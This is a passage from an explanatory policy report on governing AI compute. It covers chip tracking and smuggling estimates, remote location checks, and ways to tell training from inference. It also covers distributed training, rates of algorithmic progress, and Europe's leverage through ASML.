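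Packaging and memory are also the scarce parts. They limited AI chip production in 2025, while processors did not, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Anyone running a secret production line would have to divert supplies that other buyers were waiting for.

Each chip would then need an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret digital key inside the silicon. Every company that handled the chip would sign for it, and inspectors would compare the number of chips leaving one site with the number arriving at the next. Testing needs particular attention because a chip may travel to several test sites before it reaches a customer. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes shipments that the American non-profit C4ADS traced from Taiwan to Vietnam. The trips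 looked plausible because Vietnam has testing plants, but some of the chips then went on to Hong Kong.

Astral Codex Ten calls controlling the supply of new chips easy, and Barnett considers it much easier than finding old ones. The known smuggling cases support this view, since the chips were diverted after leaving the factory, while server makers, distributors and cloud companies had them. But the United States and China would also have to let each other's auditors into their factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's 2026 output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, on assumptions it calls very aggressive. Although that is a small share of the market, it would be a large gap in a regime meant to account for nearly every chip if Chinese factories were not audited.

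Rapid growth in computing capacity would help inspectors at first. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in one year. If that pace continued and inspectors registered every new chip from a given day, registered chips would provide about 62 percent of capacity after one year and 85 percent after two. The older, unregistered chips would still exist, though, and Barnett warns that a small untracked share of a huge stock may be enough for a large training run.

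### Finding the chips already sold

Most existing chips have well-known owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The US government could require inventories from these five companies and check them against the chipmakers' invoices, but accounting for the remaining chips would take more work.

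Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods of detection by how much cooperation they need.

| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Little or no access | Satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Permission from the suspected country | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
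| Rules about the hardware | Chips that reveal their location or report on their own use |

Satellites and energy monitoring work best on large sites. In March 2025 Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The substations and cooling equipment at a site that size are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared pictures of Colossus and a site at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates with company announcements, and found discrepancies at both.

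Satellite pictures can expose a false construction schedule, but they cannot show which chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* database combines satellite pictures with building permits and knowledge of how companies build such sites. In November 2025 it covered only about 15 percent of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and could do more, but a site with a few thousand chips may draw no more power than a factory, so it could be hard to tell apart from one.

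For smaller sites, investigators depend more on paperwork. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can use the $3.2 billion gap to decide where to look, but it does not prove smuggling, since customs offices can classify goods differently. A government that wanted to hide its purchases could stop publishing the figures.

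Sales records become more useful when someone visits the buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found about 86,000. But inspectors may miss smuggling if they are looking for something else. A Chinese company placed a $120 million order through a broker, and the order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

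Whistleblowers can reveal what outsiders cannot see. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting employees who can confirm or dispute their employers' claims about AI development, and says that companies' reports on themselves cannot replace outside checks. Legal protection helps little when the state itself runs the secret project. An informant would then need a safe way to contact foreigners and probably a way to leave the country, perhaps with their family.

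### Smuggling under American export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep its best AI chips out of China. These controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking. The Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The United States relaxed that restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports. By September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, American officials were considering sales of the H20 and the stronger H200 case by case. China discouraged its companies from buying American chips but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

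Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

The publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, worth about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company. The chips Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites make up another 111,000. Courts have not ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

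To estimate total smuggling from the alleged cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Its middle guess was 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The two methods gave totals of about 530,000 and 700,000, and their rough agreement lends the estimates some support. Other researchers' similar results add less support because the estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The analyst Aqib Zakaria used that figure in his estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's model for its own dealer estimate.

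Much less shows up in individual shipment records. In Chinese purchasing documents from July 2025 to January 2026, C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. It traced another $13.4 million of chips through Southeast Asia and India between 2022 and 2025. Its largest category was sales through shell companies, whose owners are hard to identify.

These figures may be a poor guide to what would happen under a treaty that China had signed. Under the export controls, Beijing had no duty to help, and reselling a restricted chip is legal inside China. If the Chinese government wanted a treaty to work, it could question the dealers and visit their customers, but if it wanted to cheat, it could hide chips far better than a broker can.

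The Biden administration came closest to creating a worldwide register. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. Cloud companies could have obtained special authorisation for larger projects, but according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, they would have had to track their chips around the world, report on them regularly and limit Chinese equipment in their data centres. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Many governments had resented the caps because the US was treating them as possible smugglers and had given them no say in the rules.

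### How much is 1.5 percent?

The forecasters behind Plan A estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, as Astral Codex Ten reports. The inspectors would find the big data centres by their size and power use, and trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Additional research for Plan A* calls the group's modelling of hidden projects a "current best guess".

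Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and were running about 16 million. Losing track of even 1.5 percent of the running chips would leave 0.015 × 16 million = 240,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

That is 2.4 times the top of Barnett's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a frontier model. It is also slightly larger than Colossus was in March 2025, although companies have since built bigger clusters. In April 2026 xAI was expanding to 555,000 chips, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026).

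No single government would control all the missing chips, so the table divides them by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The table applies those shares to the running chips. The last column shows how long the missing chips would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run that American developers once had to report. This assumes that the chips work together and that each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is optimistic.

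| Location | Running at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Missing 1.5 percent | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16 million | 240,000 | 5 days |
| United States | 11.5 million | 173,000 | 1 week |
| China | 1.6 million | 24,000 | 7 weeks |

A hidden Chinese stock of 24,000 chips would be much less alarming than one of 240,000, though still within Barnett's range. It would also be easier to hide because it would draw less power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the company's computers drew 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 240,000 would draw about 260 megawatts and 24,000 about 26 megawatts.

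The smuggling estimate suggests that 98.5 percent is too optimistic for China. If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to find more than 96 percent of them to reach the target, even if they found every other chip. Many smuggled chips are probably in large data centres, where inspectors could find them without sales records. The others have false paperwork or none, so inspectors could not trace them through the customer records that Plan A relies on.

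Outsiders also could not easily confirm that inspectors had reached the target. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges for most of its estimates, with the high end about twice the low end, and it does not subtract chips that have worn out. Subtracting the chips inspectors had found from such an uncertain total would reveal little about a missing 1.5 percent. Outsiders would need the manufacturers' lists of individual chips.

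The same hidden percentage of chips will also amount to more compute every year. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports that the world could have 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, and 1.5 percent of that would be 3 million.

Under Plan A, the huge legal stock would make hidden chips less useful. One version of the scenario gives a secret project about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. Plan A's supporters calculate that it would take more than a decade for hidden chips to produce a decisive strategic advantage. MIRI's treaty would not have this protection, because its members would hold back their own AI. On the table's assumptions, 24,000 hidden chips running for half a day could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations.

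### Can a chip report its own location?

A trusted server could check roughly where a chip is if the chip holds a secret key. The server would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with the key, and the server would time the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore and could not appear to be nearby. Its owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

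This check needs no visit and reveals only a general location. But anyone who extracted a chip's key could send its responses from somewhere else, so chips would need better protection against tampering. Inspectors would also have to investigate chips that stopped responding, because they could not tell remotely whether a chip was broken or stolen.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that helps honest owners keep track of where their chips are, but smugglers would not install it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on the advanced chips that American companies export. In a treaty between rivals, China would hardly trust checks that ran only through American servers, so each side would need its own servers and a way to examine the chip's design.

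Location checks also miss customers who rent chips over the internet. A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia without moving any hardware. The Remote Access Security Act, another bill from 2025, would extend export controls to this kind of use. On 16 November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for Congress. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Data centres have to find out who their customers are. Exporters also need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the exporter reports the shipments monthly.

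ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. The rule could therefore matter a great deal, but ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce it. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies can still rent chips.

### Telling training from inference

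Once inspectors have found a data centre and counted its chips, they still need to know whether it is training a large model or answering customers' questions (inference). The same chips can do either job, but they communicate differently. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and must constantly combine their changes to its weights. In inference, a small group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and work independently of the others.

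A verifier could therefore let chips communicate quickly within small groups and slow the links between groups. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and each group has to send about that much data after every training step. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, each transfer would take 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, so a training run of 100,000 steps would last 25 years. The limit would hardly affect inference, because even 10,000 words of text per second would use less than a thousandth of the link's capacity.

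Developers can partly get around slow links by compressing the data and exchanging it less often. So far the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Reinforcement learning is a more immediate complication because it requires moving much less data than ordinary training. The model practises by attempting many problems, so most of the chips are doing inference most of the time. The developer still has to send them updated weights, which would be conspicuous over slow links.

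Sampled recomputation gives the verifier more detail. The data centre keeps a record of each job, including the model, the input and the result, and gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents but would expose any later change. The verifier then picks some jobs at random and reruns them on trusted computers. If 1 percent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent are false, the verifier needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

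The records must also account for all the time the chips were available. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 60 million, the remaining 12 million would be enough to run almost 17,000 chips all month on something else. The operator may say the chips were idle, so inspectors would also want electricity readings. A dishonest operator might also pad the records by claiming the same work twice.

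Rerunning a job does not always give exactly the same result. AI chips perform huge numbers of additions in parallel, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on their order. If the verifier allows for small differences, an operator may be able to hide something in them. Developers could use software that always adds in the same order, though it would run somewhat slower. The trusted computers also have to be in a place both sides accept, because they would handle the operator's most valuable secrets.

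Chips could do some of the record-keeping. Nvidia's recent AI chips can already produce a signed statement of their identity and software. Nvidia built the feature mainly to protect cloud customers' data, not to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chip and has a laboratory. A stronger version could count operations or occasionally save a fingerprint of a model's weights, but would probably require new chips. Monitoring devices attached to existing servers might be ready sooner, although inspectors would have to guard them against tampering too.

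| Method | State of development | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | In use for other weapons treaties | Foreign staff at sensitive sites |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Ordinary network parts, but no proven system for rivals | The site can no longer train large models |
| Sampled recomputation | Research prototypes | Rerunning 1 percent of the work takes about 1 percent more compute, plus a trusted site |
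| Chips that sign records of their use | Basic version on sale, tamper-resistant version still to come | New chip designs and several years of replacement |
| Switching chips off | Available now | All the income and services that the chips provide |

People disagree about how soon a complete system could be ready. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years, and its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the 2026 assessment that found no mechanism good enough for governance, suggests more caution. Engineers might build working devices in two years, but the United States and China would each want time to test them against attacks before relying on them.

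If governments needed an agreement sooner, they could switch chips off. Barnett describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from a rival state would confirm that the chips had no power. Anyone can understand the result, and nobody has to reveal a model. But customers would lose the services those chips provided, so governments could switch off part of the stock much more easily than all of it.

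Ruling out training would not be enough if existing models could automate AI research. According to Barnett, verifiers would then also have to recognise forbidden work or check that chips ran only approved models, even in small clusters.

### Military and classified sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have computers they will not want foreigners to examine. Barnett expects governments to resist including the chips in these computers in a count. A government that saw a treaty coming might stockpile chips at military or intelligence sites. Even an honest government would struggle to reassure its rivals, because it would have to show that many closed buildings did not contain a large AI cluster.

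The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. AI inspectors could also choose rooms at random, but they would come to look at the computers, which chemical inspectors agree not to see. The model is also largely untested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

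Inspectors could instead measure only the power and cooling capacity of a military site from outside, without learning what its computers do. Suppose each side could exempt 20 sites of up to 5 megawatts each. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, one site could hold about 4,500 and all 20 about 90,000. That is close to the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model, so the treaty would have to limit the total exemption as well as the size of each site. Inspectors would also need some assurance that fast cables did not connect the sites.

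A cap of this kind would be easier to accept while armed forces needed few AI chips. As they came to depend on AI for intelligence analysis or planning, they would ask for larger exemptions, and the exempted chips could also train models. MSADS would move frontier compute to shared sites, but its members would still want proof that nobody had kept a large cluster at a military base.

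## How long would control of computing power keep working?

Even a complete register of the world's AI chips would become much less useful if developers needed fewer chips each year or no longer had to gather them in one place. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. He assumes a regime much like MIRI's draft treaty. A government that only wanted to slow or steer AI development would need most of the same measures, so his analysis also applies to Plan A and MSADS.

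### Fifteen ways to lose control

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners subvert the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | |
| Training limits | | Distributed training spreads; research restrictions fail | Algorithms improve; new methods appear, including inference scaling |
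| Dangerous models | | | Someone builds one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; alliances shift or war breaks out | |

All five pathways in the last column involve knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost. Most of the reversible pathways depend on political decisions that a later government could change. The loss of chips is partly reversible, since a determined state could still find some of them.

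One pathway can also lead to another. Barnett judges that eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to someone building a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition includes any model that could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, so the irreversible step might come before any model looked alarming in itself.

Barnett finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it, so he advises governments to act early. But this uncertainty would justify early action in any year, so the case for urgency depends on how fast the trends are moving.

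### How fast does the need for compute fall?

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, and sixtyfold at the high end. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better data contributes to it too. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a hundredfold fall takes log 100 ÷ log *r* years. The last column below shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a model trained two years from now with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty.

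| Yearly fall | Time for a hundredfold fall | Today's equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 2 years | 10²⁶ |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Training GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell tenfold each year, a developer could surpass GPT-5 after two years without crossing the treaty's limit. Inspectors would still have to approve that training run, but by then sixteen unmonitored chips could easily train a model as capable as the smallest ones the treaty would ban today.

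Existing laws have the same weakness. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10²⁶. If those thresholds stay fixed, developers will be able to build steadily more capable models below them. Legislators can lower the thresholds, but each cut extends the rules to more small companies and universities.

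Cheaper hardware lets more people afford a training run of any given size. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-term gain in compute per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of nine each year.

### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates measure different things. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, so the figure leaves out later stages, such as the training that teaches a model to reason through a problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests of ability into one scale and arrives at about sixfold.

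The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also led the drafting of MIRI's treaty, looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, he measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it fell. The weighted average was close to 60× per year and the median was 16×, but results for single levels ranged from about 2× to 30,000×. His overall estimate was 20× per year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

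One critic suspected that the high figures came from two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed them, the average was 44 and the median stayed the same, and the critic withdrew the point. Other objections stand. Developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests, and part of reasoning models' scores comes from using more compute when they answer. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress.

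Scher measured how quickly others can catch up with a level of ability that somebody else has reached. That is the right measure of how fast a dangerous skill would spread, but catching up is easier when there is a leader to copy. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability using 3 percent of its training compute. If a treaty halted work on more capable models, latecomers could still learn from existing models but would have no better ones to copy, so their progress would probably slow.

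The gain from new algorithms may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though this extrapolates across at least five orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds, the owner of a small hidden cluster gains much less from new algorithms than the table above implies.

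Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates of yearly progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its best guess is tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold. It attributes most of the gain to better training data. That would complicate MIRI's plan to monitor about 5,000 researchers, since many other people collect, filter and write data. The estimates are too uncertain to base a timetable on, but if a regime assumed threefold progress and the actual rate was tenfold, it would have half as long to adjust as it had planned.

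### Training on scattered computers

During training, chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections by the usual method would take 5,000 years.

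A family of methods called DiLoCo avoids much of the communication otherwise needed to train a model across several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, and they compress what they send. The copies drift apart in the meantime, which wastes some of the work. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI roughly projects that using 10,000 sites would be equivalent to cutting it by a factor of 6.

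The largest well-documented run of this kind is Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026 with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half of MIRI's limit and less than 1 percent of the estimate for GPT-5. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that about twenty participants each used eight Nvidia B200 chips, and that the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was outdated by 2026.

0G Labs (2026) claims an earlier record for a model with 107 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, against Covenant's 72 billion, but parameter counts are a poor guide to the compute used. The network behind Covenant was planning a trillion-parameter run by April, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article by an advocate of the technology, still gave the 72-billion-parameter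 run as the record in late July.

These records may understate what a government or rich company could do. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish decentralised training, which pools the computers of many contributors, from distributed training across several clusters. A single owner with a large budget could train across its own clusters without recruiting outside contributors. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from a simulation that a well-funded developer could exceed every existing or proposed training limit while keeping each site below the monitoring thresholds. The simulation extrapolates a long way from small experiments, so its cost estimates for the largest scales are very uncertain.

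Training runs distributed over several sites can still be easy to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over about a dozen sites, each of which would be an enormous data centre easily visible to satellites. Runs are harder to detect when they use small sites, or when customers divide them between several cloud companies so that none of the companies has to report them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this division between companies to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

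Rahman rates six counter-measures:

| Counter-measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
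| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

He recommends the last four. The limit on memory would close a gap in MIRI's draft, which defines a large cluster only by its computing speed, although memory also determines how big a model a site can train. A tighter rule would make evasion harder, though not impossible, because an evader would need more sites and therefore more staff who might report the project.

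None of the measures gets a high rating against a state. Governments could probably stop a company from training a large model in scattered buildings if they had registered most of the chips. They would have much less success against another government that owned the buildings, employed the engineers and could punish informants.

### From a few large sites to many small ones

A training limit works best when a model's abilities are largely settled by the end of training. Reasoning models complicate this because they give better answers when they compute for longer. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and make up some of the difference by using more computing power each time it runs, which researchers call inference scaling. If dangerous results required a huge amount of inference, the user would need a large cluster, which inspectors could look for. A dangerous model that ran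 on a few chips would be much harder to contain.

The leading open models already fit on thirteen H100 chips, since their files are about one terabyte and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. A 1.5 percent gap in the count would leave inspectors unaware of 24,000 chips in China. Their owners could divide them into 1,500 clusters of sixteen, each running its own copy of a model.

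Inspectors can enforce a training limit by concentrating on large data centres, but to contain a leaked model they would have to check small groups of chips in universities, offices and rented server rooms. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult. He would prepare by limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from cloud companies, which would keep the hardware in places governments can find. But that would make those customers more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and European governments are trying to avoid such dependence.

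No inspector could prove that every copy of a dangerous model had been deleted, because developers hold copies of the weights on many chips during training and save more along the way. Barnett proposes monitoring the developer's inference from then on, but accepts that this might come too late. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people could download them.

A model that could automate AI research would be especially damaging to a regime based on training limits. People could use it to find better algorithms through inference alone, on unmonitored chips, and each discovery would cut the compute needed to train the next model. Restrictions on human researchers would do little to prevent this.

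Pooling inference chips, as MSADS proposes, would help until the IOCCR began returning them to members. Before returning any, the IOCCR would need to be confident that no dangerous model had leaked, which it could not prove.

### Could China do without foreign chips?

Export controls, and any treaty that relies on suppliers, would weaken if China could make enough advanced chips itself. Barnett considers today's concentrated supply chain worth protecting, and recommends keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections. He notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

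Chinese production is still small, but a small share may be enough for a dangerous project. If the world's 16 million running H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the increase would be about 26 million. If Nvidia supplied half of that and Huawei produced 4 percent as much as Nvidia, a generous estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That is five times the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

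Memory may hold Huawei back more than processors do. China depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis identified memory as Huawei's main bottleneck in September 2025. If a Chinese company learned to mass-produce this memory, China could make more AI chips even without better processors.

Chinese factories also lack EUV machines, which only ASML supplies, so they have to print fine patterns in several steps with older equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reliable mass production would presumably take longer.

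Even if China became self-sufficient in chips, MIRI's treaty and MSADS could still work, provided China declared its factories and admitted inspectors. But other states would have less to offer it in return and less to threaten it with.

### How many years could control buy?

Supporters of compute governance can accept most of this and still argue that control would gain valuable time. Frontier developers still use enormous clusters. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the biggest frontier runs. Decentralised runs were growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. On those trends, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

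Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend will last that long, because the networks would run short of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth roughly $30 billion, might perform 3 × 10²⁷, but it would need funding.

Restricting large clusters might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the restrictions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Researchers limited to small clusters might therefore miss the next major advance.

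The fact that small clusters fall behind the frontier is reassuring only if the danger is confined to frontier models. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the risk depends on how soon a small cluster can train one that reaches that level, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Suppose, for illustration, that the first dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s running for a year could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of that. Algorithmic progress would close the gap in about seven years if it cut the compute needed threefold each year, about four years at sixfold, and less than two at sixtyfold.

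Rahman assumes that efficiency would still improve by 50 percent a year under MIRI's treaty, which restricts research. At that rate, the gap would last almost nineteen years. The research restrictions would therefore add more time than any plausible improvement in counting chips, but they would be the hardest part of the treaty for governments to verify.

Control would delay a government much less if it had hidden chips before the treaty began. A stock of 24,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁷ operations in about sixteen months, even without algorithmic progress, if the owner could make the chips work together efficiently. If someone stole or published the weights of a dangerous model, anyone who obtained them would not need to train the model again.

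Results over the next few years would show whether control can provide much extra time. Covenant-72B's successors would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2027 if decentralised training kept growing twentyfold a year. If the largest decentralised run by then were much smaller, that would support the view that a shortage of chips holds these networks back, whereas a run near the frontier would refute it. Larger experiments comparing old and new algorithms could show whether small clusters gain less from the new ones than large clusters do.

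Scher made a forecast that researchers can already check. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on a widely used index of ability. He predicted that a year later a model could score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold fall. His critic predicted a thirteenfold fall. A fall of only three or four times would suggest that governments have longer than Barnett fears, provided that the index still measures the same thing.

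## How much control over the chip supply does Europe have?

Europe's power over the supply of AI chips comes mostly from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on chips. Chipmakers cannot expand production of frontier AI chips without those machines. But Europe gets most of its cloud computing and its best AI models from American companies, and the US government can cut off both far faster than a halt in ASML's work would reduce the supply of chips.

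### What ASML makes, and why it has no rival

A lithography machine builds up a chip layer by layer by shining patterns of light onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because they use a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print in one pass a pattern that would take a DUV machine several passes.

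EUV light is difficult to produce and to steer. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, and Zeiss, also German, is the only supplier of the mirrors. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, developed the light source.

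ASML's *2025 Annual Report* counts 5,100 suppliers. A competitor would have to rebuild the critical parts of that network, then persuade chipmakers to risk a factory worth tens of billions of euros on an unproven machine. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the industry, both worked on EUV and gave up. ASML took about thirteen years to get from its first prototypes in 2006 to mass-produced chips, with financial help from Intel, TSMC and Samsung. One of those prototypes went to imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, where chipmakers still test new machines and processes years before using them in factories. Closing imec would delay future generations of chips but would hardly affect current production.

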